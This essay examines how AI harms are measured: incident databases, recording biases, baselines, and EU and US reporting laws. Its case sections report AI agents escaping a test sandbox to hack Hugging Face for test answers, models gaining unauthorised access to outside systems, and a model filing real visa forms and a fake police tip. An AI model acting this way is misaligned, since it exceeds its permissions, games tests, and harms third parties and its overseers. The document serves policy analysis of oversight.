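# Why some AI harms resist measurement and how to build indicators anyway

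## What a rate of harm consists of

An AI incident is a specific event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Two public databases collect such events, mainly from news reports: the AI Incident Database (AIID), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Their totals have risen steeply. Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*, gives 233 AIID incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, and 435 AIM incidents for that database's busiest month, January 2026. Officials and journalists want to use such figures to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous. Most of the useful concepts for doing so come from epidemiologists and crime statisticians, who also have to judge trends from reported cases when diseases and offences often go unreported.

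Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, lists four possible explanations for a doubling of reported AI incidents in a year: systems fail more often, people report more, detection has improved, or twice as much AI is in use. These explanations call for quite different responses, but the count alone can't distinguish between them. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, presents the yearly totals of 149, 233 and 362 as an acceleration of documented harm without separating these explanations. It infers that deployment is outrunning safety checks, which may well be true but can't be established from the totals.

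### The count identity

A recorded count is the product of three quantities:

**recorded count = exposure × harm rate × recording probability**

Exposure is the number of opportunities for the harm to occur, such as users, conversations, decisions or miles driven. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure. The recording probability is the chance that a harmful event ends up in the database. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of recorded events. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separate the same three factors. The papers share several authors, so their agreement is weak confirmation, but the relationship is arithmetic and doesn't depend on it.

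Suppose people use a chatbot 100 million times in a year, 20 of every million uses end in harm, and one harm in twenty reaches a database. Then 2,000 harms occur and the database records 100 of them. The next year it records 200. The table uses invented numbers to show four ways the count could double.

| | Uses | Harms per million uses | Harms that occurred | Recording probability | Recorded count |
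|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Year 2: more use | 200 million | 20 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Year 2: worse systems | 100 million | 40 | 4,000 | 5% | 200 |
| Year 2: more attention | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Year 2: everything moves | 300 million | 10 | 3,000 | 6.7% | 200 |

If use doubled, each use is as safe as before but twice as many harms occur. A regulator has no new fault to look for, but support for victims needs twice the capacity, and systems would have to become twice as safe to bring total harm back to its old level. If the systems got worse, the regulator should find out what changed, perhaps a new model version or a dropped safeguard, and may want a new version withdrawn. If only attention grew, no more harm occurred than the year before, and a crackdown would be a response to a change in press coverage. In the last row,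 the systems became twice as safe per use, but total harm rose by half and the count doubled. A minister who saw only the count would probably conclude that safety work had failed.

Something close to that last row has happened in practice. By extrapolating OpenAI's figures to all chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US conversations in which a chatbot handled suicidal thoughts or self-harm badly rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. They estimated that all conversations on those subjects rose from 4 million to 12 million, so the share handled badly fell from about 60 percent to 33 percent.

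The three factors multiply, so their growth factors do too. The AIID's count grew by a factor of 1.55 between 2024 and 2025. Assuming recording stayed the same, the harm rate fell by 22 percent if exposure doubled over that year, but rose by 24 percent if exposure grew by only a quarter. Nobody has the exposure figure needed to decide between these cases.

The identity holds only for one kind of harm with one kind of exposure, and only if every record is a true case. Miles driven and images generated have no meaningful sum, so a grand total of AI incidents has no usable denominator. Dividing the product by the share of records that are true cases, which epidemiologists call the predictive value positive, corrects for false records. At a value of 0.8, a database with 100 true records also contains 25 false ones, for a total of 125.

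### What counts as a case

Measuring a rate of harm starts with a case definition, a written rule for what counts as one instance of the harm. *Introduction to Epidemiology*, a textbook lesson from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts this step before three others: counting the cases, dividing by a suitable denominator and comparing the resulting rates. If everyone uses the same definition, a difference between two years is likely to be real rather than a result of how people classified the cases.

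Definitions can be loose or strict. The US definition of a suspected rubella case includes any generalized rash that comes on suddenly, so it catches most rubella, along with measles, chickenpox and drug allergies. An investigator tracing the source of a salmonella outbreak will prefer to count only laboratory-confirmed infections and accept missing some. Definitions of AI harm could differ just as widely. Counting every injury where the victim had been using a chatbot would produce a very different total from counting only those where the chatbot's advice led to the injury.

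A change of definition alone can double a count. On 1 January 1993, US health authorities widened the definition of AIDS, chiefly by adding people with HIV whose immune-cell counts had dropped below a set threshold. CDC's *Impact of the Expanded AIDS Surveillance Case Definition for Adolescents and Adults* shows that reported cases rose by 111 percent in one year, from 49,016 to 103,500, while cases that met the old definition fell by 2 percent, to 48,068. Part of the increase was backlog, because doctors had diagnosed 56 percent of the 1993 cases in earlier years. As the backlog ran down, reports to CDC fell by 28 percent, from 88,075 in the first nine months of 1993 to 63,101 in the same months of 1994.

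Someone with only the totals would have concluded that the epidemic had doubled and then started to recede. CDC could avoid that mistake because it counted cases under both the old and new definitions. CDC noted that even this comparison was imperfect, because some patients recorded under the new criteria also had an illness on the old list that no one reported.

### New cases and standing cases

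Incidence is the number of new cases during a period, usually expressed as a share of the people at risk. Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition at a given moment or during a given period, whenever it began. A worked example in CDC's training text gives three different figures for the same ten illnesses in a group of 20 people over one year. Four of the illnesses are new, and 18 people are alive at mid-year, so the incidence is 22 per 100. Seven of those 18 people are ill on the mid-year date, a prevalence of 39 percent. Ten of the original 20 are ill at some point during the year, a prevalence of 50 percent.

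For a rare condition in a steady state, prevalence is roughly incidence multiplied by average duration. Two new cases per 1,000 people per year give a prevalence of 1 per 1,000 if each lasts six months, and 10 per 1,000 if each lasts five years. So prevalence can rise while new cases hold steady, because people take longer to recover. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency* describes incidence as a measure for studying causes and prevalence as one mostly for allocating resources. Among AI harms, incidence suits fraud with a cloned voice, because each case has a date. Emotional dependence on a chatbot has no clear first day, so prevalence suits it better.

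The denominator of an incidence figure should include only people who could have become cases and should allow for people who leave. CDC describes a four-year study of 2,100 women in which 16 developed heart disease and many dropped out. Dividing by the starting headcount gives 1.9 cases per 1,000 women per year. Dividing by the 6,400 person-years of observation gives 2.5. The first figure is lower because it counts women who dropped out as healthy for the rest of the study. An AI company would make the same error if it divided harms by the number of people who had ever opened an account.

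### Baseline and counterfactual

A rate can be judged high or low only by comparison. A baseline is the level of a harm before AI, or without it, against which someone can judge a change. These two levels are easily confused, and they can give different answers. Suppose a country had 1,000 victims of telephone fraud a year, and the number was already growing by 10 percent annually when voice-cloning tools appeared. Two years later it has 1,210 a year. That is 21 percent more than before the tools appeared, but it may be no more than the counterfactual, meaning the number there would have been without them, because the old trend alone would have produced 1,210.

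Santoro makes a similar point about medicine. Even if a hospital perfectly measured bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision, it would need a controlled comparison with unassisted care to know whether AI caused them. If 30 of every 10,000 patients were harmed with AI-assisted care and 40 of every 10,000 similar patients were harmed without it, AI would have reduced the number harmed by ten, even though all 30 cases might appear in an incident database.

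### Noise, bias and drift

Noise scatters a measurement on either side of the truth, while bias pushes it the same way every time. When events are independent, the chance scatter in a count is about its square root, so a true average of 100 incidents a year will often show up as 90 or 110. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore means little, but a rise from 10,000 to 11,000 is far more than chance would produce. More data makes noise relatively smaller but doesn't reduce bias. A database that captures 5 percent of harms misses 95 percent of them whether it holds a hundred records or a hundred thousand.

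A constant bias makes the level wrong but can leave the trend accurate. Dividing one year's count by the previous year's cancels the recording probability, because it is the same factor in both counts. According to CDC's guidelines for evaluating disease surveillance, a system that detects only a small share of cases can still be used to watch trends, as long as that share stays reasonably constant.

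The next table, again with invented numbers, shows what happens when it does not. Exposure is constant and harm falls by 10 percent a year.

| Year | Harms that occurred | Count if recording stays at 5% | Recording probability, drifting | Count with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% | 100 |
| 2 | 1,800 | 90 | 6.5% | 117 |
| 3 | 1,620 | 81 | 8% | 130 |
| 4 | 1,458 | 73 | 10% | 146 |

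With constant recording, the count falls by 27 percent, as harm does, although it stays far below the true level. With drift, the count rises by 46 percent. Even a small drift can reverse the direction of the trend. When harm falls by 10 percent, an increase in the recording probability from 5 percent to anything above 5.6 percent makes the count rise, and readers can't tell from the count alone that recording has changed.

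According to CDC, the usual causes of drift are heightened awareness of a condition, new diagnostic tests and changes in the method of surveillance. It is reasonable to suspect at least the first for AI since 2022. Abraham and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.12 between the AIID's monthly self-driving incidents and the crash reports that California requires. The AIID had at most four of these incidents in any month, so some of the mismatch must be noise.

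A pooled count of incidents can also change when total harm and the probability of recording each kind of harm stay the same. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that incident records favour acute, legally visible events over slow ones such as growing dependency. Suppose a database always captures 20 percent of acute harms and 1 percent of slow ones. With 1,000 harms of each kind, it records 210. If the mix shifts to 1,500 acute and 500 slow, it records 305, a rise of 45 percent with no change in total harm. This is a good reason to count each kind of harm separately.

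### What an indicator has to do

An indicator is a number that is produced regularly, has a stated error, and tracks a harm well enough to guide decisions. Many numbers about AI harm are produced regularly but don't meet this definition.

A rate of harm has to measure the intended thing. The OECD notes on AIM's website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. That is a proper ratio, but it describes news coverage rather than the danger of using AI.

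A rate of harm has to be measured the same way each year, with the same case definition, the same collection method and, as CDC adds, the same source for the denominator. Methods do sometimes have to improve. The AIDS figures suggest that the old and new rules can be used side by side until it is clear how much the change shifts the count.

An estimate has to be reported with its error. Mengesha and colleagues do this for their chatbot estimate, giving 59 percent weight to the reading that use grew while harm per use fell, 10 percent to the reading that both grew, and 32 percent to the possibility that the data are inconclusive. These weights are harder to quote than a single figure but much more useful to someone who has to act on the estimate.

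A rate of harm also has to be available in time to act on it. CDC cites a study of *Shigella*, a bacterium that causes dysentery, in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after symptoms began. By then, the patient's contacts could already have infected others. Incident databases have delays too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new AIID entries between May and July 2026 and cautioned that the lag between an event and its entry varies considerably. Recent months therefore tend to look quieter than they were, and an analyst may report an improvement that disappears once later entries are added. For harms that build slowly, early data on exposure may matter more than quick case counts. CDC gives the example of lead poisoning, where officials test children's blood and remove the source of the lead before any child falls ill.

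## How AI incidents are recorded now

The probability that a harm is recorded in a public database is the product of the probabilities of passing each step along the way. Someone first has to notice the harm, connect it with an AI system, keep a record of it and tell someone else, and cases drop out at every step. Mengesha and colleagues describe this route as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. Most AI harms are probably lost at one of the first four, before any database editor could see them.

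### From a harm to a database entry

An Australian case that the AI Incident Database added in September 2026 got through all six. A patient agreed to let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The software falsely claimed that she used psychedelic mushrooms, and the claim ended up in her medical record.

She had to find out what the record said (detection), and many patients never read theirs. She then had to realise that the software had made the error (attribution). She knew AI was involved because she had been asked for her consent, but a patient who didn't know would probably have blamed the doctor. The false note served as evidence (recording). She told her story to the Australian broadcaster ABC, which published it on 14 August (disclosure). Someone submitted the article to the AIID, which listed it five weeks later (capture), and the editors accepted that it fitted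 their definition of an incident (scope).

The table follows 10,000 harms of three kinds through the same filters. All the pass rates are invented, and each applies only to the cases that got through the filter before it.

| Filter | Serious robotaxi collision | False note by a medical scribe | Unfair credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 100% → 10,000 | 20% → 2,000 | 10% → 1,000 |
| Attribution | 95% → 9,500 | 60% → 1,200 | 20% → 200 |
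| Recording | 100% → 9,500 | 90% → 1,080 | 50% → 100 |
| Disclosure | 80% → 7,600 | 5% → 54 | 5% → 5 |
| Capture | 75% → 5,700 | 50% → 27 | 20% → 1 |
| Scope | 100% → 5,700 | 100% → 27 | 50% → 0.5 |

The three harms were equally common, but robotaxis account for more than 99 percent of the entries. None of the rates for credit scores is implausibly low by itself, but multiplying them together gives only one entry for every 20,000 harms.

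The table also shows where effort would add the most cases to the database. It would gain three cases if every scribe error left a lasting record, and 27 if twice as many patients went public. A burst of press interest in medical scribes could, within months, double the number of patients who go public.

Mengesha and colleagues rank examples of AI harms by how likely they are to be recorded. Acute, novel harms that obviously involve AI have the best chance, particularly when the victim is an English speaker with the resources to complain, such as when an American chatbot produces something shocking and the company has to apologise. Discrimination cases that reach court and terrorism-related incidents, some of which governments keep quiet, have a moderate chance. The least likely example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes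 until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern. Mengesha and colleagues didn't measure how often each kind of harm is recorded, so the ranking is their judgement, but it fits how news reporting works.

Companies hold much of the best evidence and don't disclose most of it. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) attributes this to liability. A plaintiff's lawyer would want a candid written account of a harm and its causes, so companies have a reason not to write one. Many do collect user complaints, bug reports and flagged model flaws, which serve some of the same purposes without being labelled as harms. McGregor founded the AIID and has an interest in more sharing, but his account is partly an admission of failure, because he had expected companies and governments to build a shared pool of incident data and after eight years they haven't.

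### Two databases built from news

The AIID relies on volunteers. By mid-2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of 40 each. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit stories they come across in their own reading, while some run keyword alerts or use translation software to search non-English news. Human editors then decide whether each story describes a discrete incident.

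AIM automates nearly all of this. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles that seem to be about the same event, and language models sort the clusters into incidents, hazards and unrelated material.

The AIID and AIM also define incidents differently. In the AIID, an incident is an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. AIM requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system led, directly or indirectly, to one of a list of harms. It classifies events that could plausibly lead to such harm as hazards, so a near miss counts as an incident in the AIID but as a hazard in AIM.

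At the time of the paper, the AIID held 1,460 incidents, and AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIM had about six times as many incidents, but part of the difference came from repeated entries. By mid-September 2026, the AIID's newest entry was number 1,697, though the numbering may not match the total exactly.

The repetition occurs because AIM compares articles only within a rolling four-day window, so two articles about the same event that appear further apart can become two incidents. This happens easily because a single death can stay in the news for years, with the first reports followed by a lawsuit, a settlement and articles about the wider trend. AIM also picks up what Mengesha and colleagues call composite narratives, which describe a pattern, a warning or a potential weakness instead of one event.

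A search of AIM for American cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it returned 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and composite stories left one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Entries grew almost tenfold while cases grew threefold, and with numbers this small even the growth in cases could be chance.

The AIID has fewer duplicates but still has the problem. The same search found 12 matching entries for 2025, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were composite stories. A language model estimated that these entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, nearly all of them from two of the composite stories. One of the two was about OpenAI's own statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. A single AIID entry can therefore represent one person or tens of thousands.

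Mengesha and colleagues argue that even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm, because so much goes unreported. That is plausible for private or diffuse harms, but riskier to assume for the few kinds that journalists follow closely, where 77 entries may describe only three cases. Checking entries is also slow in AIM, which has no bulk download and limits exports to 100 results at a time.

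### Severity scores and uneven coverage

Counting incidents gives a death the same weight as a misread licence plate. The MIT AI Incident Tracker tries to correct for this. It uses a language model to sort the AIID's reports by type of risk and by cause, and to score the severity of harm in several categories, including physical injury and financial loss. Analysts can then check whether severe incidents are becoming more common among those in the database.

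By its own description, the tracker covers only reported incidents. It has no other source, so it misses everything the AIID misses. The scores also depend on what the journalist wrote. If an article appears before anyone knows how badly a victim was hurt, the model has to score the harm without that information.

Evidence on how well language models do this kind of coding is still limited. Mengesha and colleagues compared their automated assessor with a human panel on two questions, and the assessor's answers fell within the range of the panel's. They call this a sanity check because so few data points have negligible statistical significance.

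Where an event happens and who reports it also affect its chances of being recorded. Both databases lean towards events that the English-language press covers. For example, of the five most recent incidents on the AIID's front page in September 2026, three happened in the United States, one in Australia and one in Switzerland. The sources were a Californian prosecutor's press release, two local American television stations, the ABC and a Swiss news site.

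Five entries are too few to establish a pattern, but these show that an incident can enter the database long after it happens. Two concern American police officers who used the same brand of licence-plate reader to follow women they were or had been involved with. One of these comes from a local television story published in October 2022, almost four years before the AIID listed it. Perhaps a contributor was collecting similar cases in the month it was listed. The Swiss entry is about a knife attack in October 2024. It was added nearly two years later, after the news site reported, citing the indictment, that the attacker had used ChatGPT in his planning.

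The number of incidents recorded for 2022 or 2024 can therefore still change, and it depends partly on what a small group of volunteers finds interesting. AIM's count similarly depends on which outlets are monitored by the news platform that supplies it. If the platform starts to monitor more outlets in Brazil, for example, AIM will show more Brazilian incidents whether or not Brazilians suffer more harm.

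### What companies have to report

A legal duty to report could bypass several of these filters. A developer can see its own logs, so it may know about harms that neither victims nor journalists noticed. But existing duties are narrow, and most of the resulting reports are confidential.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. An incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is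 ten days for a death and two days for an infrastructure disruption or a widespread infringement.

The duty to report therefore depends on the provider attributing the harm to its system. A provider that sees no likely link between its hiring software and a pattern of rejected applicants has nothing to report, and the applicants cannot show the link themselves.

Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk (the most capable ones) to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises such models. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents covers only Article 73, so providers can't rely on it for reporting under Article 55.

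Article 73 has applied since August 2026, the start date given in the European Commission's *AI Act* notice (2025), which announced that draft guidance. Much of the commentary on the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, describes the high-risk rules as delayed. However, FPF (2026), a privacy think tank, notes in its timeline that the amendment did not change the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke (2026), a law firm, has published the Act with every change marked, and that text lists no exception for Article 73.

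The amendment delayed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment, the official reason is that technical standards and assessment bodies weren't ready. The likely result is that Article 73 already requires providers of high-risk systems to report incidents, but no system yet legally counts as high-risk. If so, the first compulsory reports will come in December 2027 at the earliest.

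Some reports may never come. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system on the market before the new date falls under the high-risk rules only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender that keeps using an unmodified scoring system from 2026 could remain outside the reporting duty indefinitely.

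Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The amendment also gave the AI Office sole supervision over many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Providers of any high-risk systems among these will report to the AI Office, which must pass the information to the national authority where the provider is based.

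In the United States, the main law in force is California's SB 53, which covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Under its reporting section, reproduced by the legal database CounselStack, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting form covers only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Members of the public can also file reports.

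These reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with anonymised totals, covering only the reports it has reviewed. Contributors couldn't turn those totals into AIID entries, but they would at least provide a count that doesn't depend on news coverage.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 both define a critical safety incident in the same words as SB 53, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to bring it out, and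 in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

A federal process for reporting AI incidents began in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how a new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must disclose incidents immediately, then put a defence official in charge of designing a procedure. A day later, three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published voluntary practices.

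The practices define a "control incident" as one where an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, does something significant that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider. An event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident is a near miss, which developers can also share. An event doesn't qualify if an outsider directed the agent's actions, for example by planting instructions for it to find.

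This definition is much wider than California's, but so far it appears only in the voluntary document. The two systems could also merge, because SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, even one that sends no reports to California. Incidents involving developers who took that route could then be missing from the state's annual totals.

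### The breach of Hugging Face

The first big test of these laws came in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing the hacking abilities of two models, one unreleased, in an environment without internet access. The agents got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

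According to KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected it with its own testing. Only OpenAI, as the developer, could trace the intrusion to its source.

Nobody was physically hurt and the financial damage was limited, so only California's fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena examine each of its conditions. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may equally have used whatever means were available without hiding anything. Deception is hard to establish when it depends on an agent's intentions. The test was designed to bring out hacking on a set task in a closed environment, so an attack on a real company arguably fell outside it. The hardest condition to meet is the materially increased risk of catastrophe, because the damage fell far short of mass casualties. Arnold and Llerena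 conclude that the law arguably did not require a report.

California agreed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office added that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason to have a threshold, but this one is harder to defend, because a developer must establish deception and catastrophic risk before reporting, when it would be more natural to investigate both after a report.

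State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but now wants California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The company informed the EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. But EU rules don't require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share lessons across the industry.

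Public knowledge of the breach therefore depends on what OpenAI chose to release. The company gave two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, access to records covering 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although it acknowledged noticing irregular activity in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. They still learned a good deal, including that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

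The breach also led other companies to look for similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access and found three incidents (Fortune, 2026). In each, a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026).

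Those figures come to about one incident per 47,000 runs. Few AI harms have a known denominator, and Anthropic could calculate this rate because it had kept the logs and searched all of them. The rate may not apply to other companies, other models or ordinary use, and an estimate based on three events is very uncertain.

News of several such incidents broke within about two weeks because developers had started looking for them. Anthropic's three cases dated from April to July, but a reader of the headlines could easily have thought that AI agents had suddenly started breaking into companies.

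The public record makes this even less clear. AIM's entry on the three cases, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, about a month after Anthropic's disclosure. The entry covers all three intrusions, so an analyst who counted it as one incident would undercount by two, although duplicates inflate AIM's count elsewhere.

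### The false police tip

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during testing. In one case a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. According to Hoefer, the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

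In another case, on 18 July, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was assigned to make up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects information on unsolved murders. The model submitted a made-up tip and, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), presented itself as someone who might know about the case. A spam filter caught the message before any detective saw it, Police1's *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case* (2026) reports.

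The spam filter prevented harm, but it also removed the best chance of early detection. The police had never read the message and had no reason to look for it, so only Anthropic could find it. Anthropic found it in late September, about ten weeks after the event, and told the police in early October. The police criticised the company for taking roughly two months to detect and report the tip.

None of the compulsory regimes seems to have applied. California's definition doesn't fit, because nobody was injured and nothing suggests that the models were deceiving Anthropic. A tip caught by a spam filter and 20 unprocessed forms also fall far short of what the EU counts as serious. The federal definition fits the visa forms better, because the model was told to use a practice copy and went beyond the limits of its task. It is more doubtful whether the definition covers the tip, because a model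 that has to invent and perform tasks on random web pages will eventually submit a form, and one could argue that it was following instructions.

Even a law that covered the tip might not have shortened the delay by much. California's 15-day deadline starts when a developer discovers an incident, and the EU's starts when the developer becomes aware of one. Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip, so if it found the tip in late September and told the police in early October, it may well have met either deadline. A developer that searches its logs once a year could comply with such a law and still report events eleven months late.

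### Proposed reforms

GovAI's brief makes seven recommendations, several of which would each address a particular reason incidents go unrecorded. Regulators would require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use, which would have brought both 2026 cases into scope. Better methods for tracing an agent to its operator would help with attribution, and rules on which data developers must preserve would help with recording. To encourage disclosure, GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. The remaining recommendations cover follow-up, with independent investigation of serious cases, plans to fix failures, and checks that developers carry out those plans and share the lessons.

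Safe harbours are likely to be the most contentious of these. Hoefer notes that a frank report of what failed and what the engineers knew is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as it is to another developer. Protection from liability would probably bring in more reports, but it could also make it harder for victims to get compensation, depending on how legislators wrote it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a milder option: letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. They would also replace California's conditions with a test of whether the government would learn something new about risk from an incident.

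Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, think the focus on a few large developers is a mistake. They work with Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab and wrote in response to New York's law, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Cheaper models can now run capable agents, and a company that releases a model for anyone to download can't see what users do with it. Matias and Zhang would base duties on how autonomously a system acts, which tools it can use and where it is deployed, and would extend reporting to everyone in the supply chain. They also warn that training can reward models for misleading testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Developers' logs may therefore be weaker evidence than the Anthropic review suggests.

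McGregor advises governments to start more cautiously, with AI security incidents, and broaden later. Governments already collect data on software vulnerabilities without much opposition, but collecting data on harms that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits is much harder politically. Starting with security incidents is probably the quickest way to get some official data, but it would leave out cases like the medical scribe and the credit score for years, and news databases already miss those kinds of harm.

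Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, help to explain why these proposals pull in different directions. They examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identified seven choices that any system has to make:

- its policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- which types of incident it covers
- whether it includes near misses or only actual harm
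- whether reporting is compulsory
- whether reporters can stay anonymous
- what happens after a report

The choices depend on each other. A regulator that wants to punish violations needs names and compulsory reports, while a body that wants engineers to admit near misses may do better with anonymity and no power to issue fines. Wei and Heim discuss thresholds above which reporting is compulsory, alongside voluntary channels. Combining the two might have suited the summer of 2026, with the Hugging Face breach reported under the compulsory rule and the police tip through the voluntary channel.

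Any of these reforms would sharply increase the number of reports in its first year, as the wider definition of AIDS did for recorded cases in 1993, so regulators should mark which reports would have qualified under the old rules. They could also ask developers for a denominator, meaning the number of test runs, users or tasks behind the incidents they report. None of GovAI's seven recommendations requires this. Anthropic published that number for its July review, so the request is reasonable.

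## Which AI harms lack a baseline

Judging whether AI has made a harm worse requires a baseline, meaning the level of that harm before AI or without it. Self-driving car crashes have one, because human drivers also crash and officials count the miles that both drive. Most other AI harms lack at least one part of this comparison, and the missing part determines which methods could help.

### Old statistics without a column for AI

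Statistics on fraud, sexual images of children and suicide long predate chatbots, but the people who designed those statistics had no reason to ask about AI.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) charts complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center back to 2001. According to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, this was the first edition to separate out AI. Of 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2 percent) referred to AI, and they accounted for $893 million (4.3 percent) of the $20.877 billion lost. No comparable figure exists for 2024.

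The count also depends on what victims noticed. Someone who loses their savings to a convincing fake video may never learn that it was fake, and the FBI said its AI figures could be too low, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Of the roughly 73,000 investment fraud complaints in 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues cite, about 4,400 mentioned AI, but about 62,000 concerned a type of cryptocurrency scam that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. AI's share could therefore be anywhere from 6 to 85 percent.

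The US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) has collected reports of suspected child sexual exploitation since 1998 and began tracking links to generative AI in January 2023. It counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Of the 2025 reports, 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had scanned the data it planned to train its models on. Those reports were of apparent matches with known abuse images, not of AI-generated images. Early accounts of the surge, including one from NCMEC, didn't explain this, according to a researcher at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

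Amazon had people review all 1,098,047 of its reports and found that 99.60 percent were false positives. It confirmed 4,376 and retracted the rest. Without Amazon's reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, six times the 2024 figure instead of 22 times. The remaining reports still cover different kinds of cases. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, generated or tried to generate AI images, while over 12,000 others concerned material that companies had found in training data.

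The older series also has breaks. A 2024 law, the REPORT Act, required platforms to report child sex trafficking and online enticement, and trafficking reports rose by 323 percent in 2025. Anyone who used total reports as a pre-AI baseline would attribute part of the law's effect to technology.

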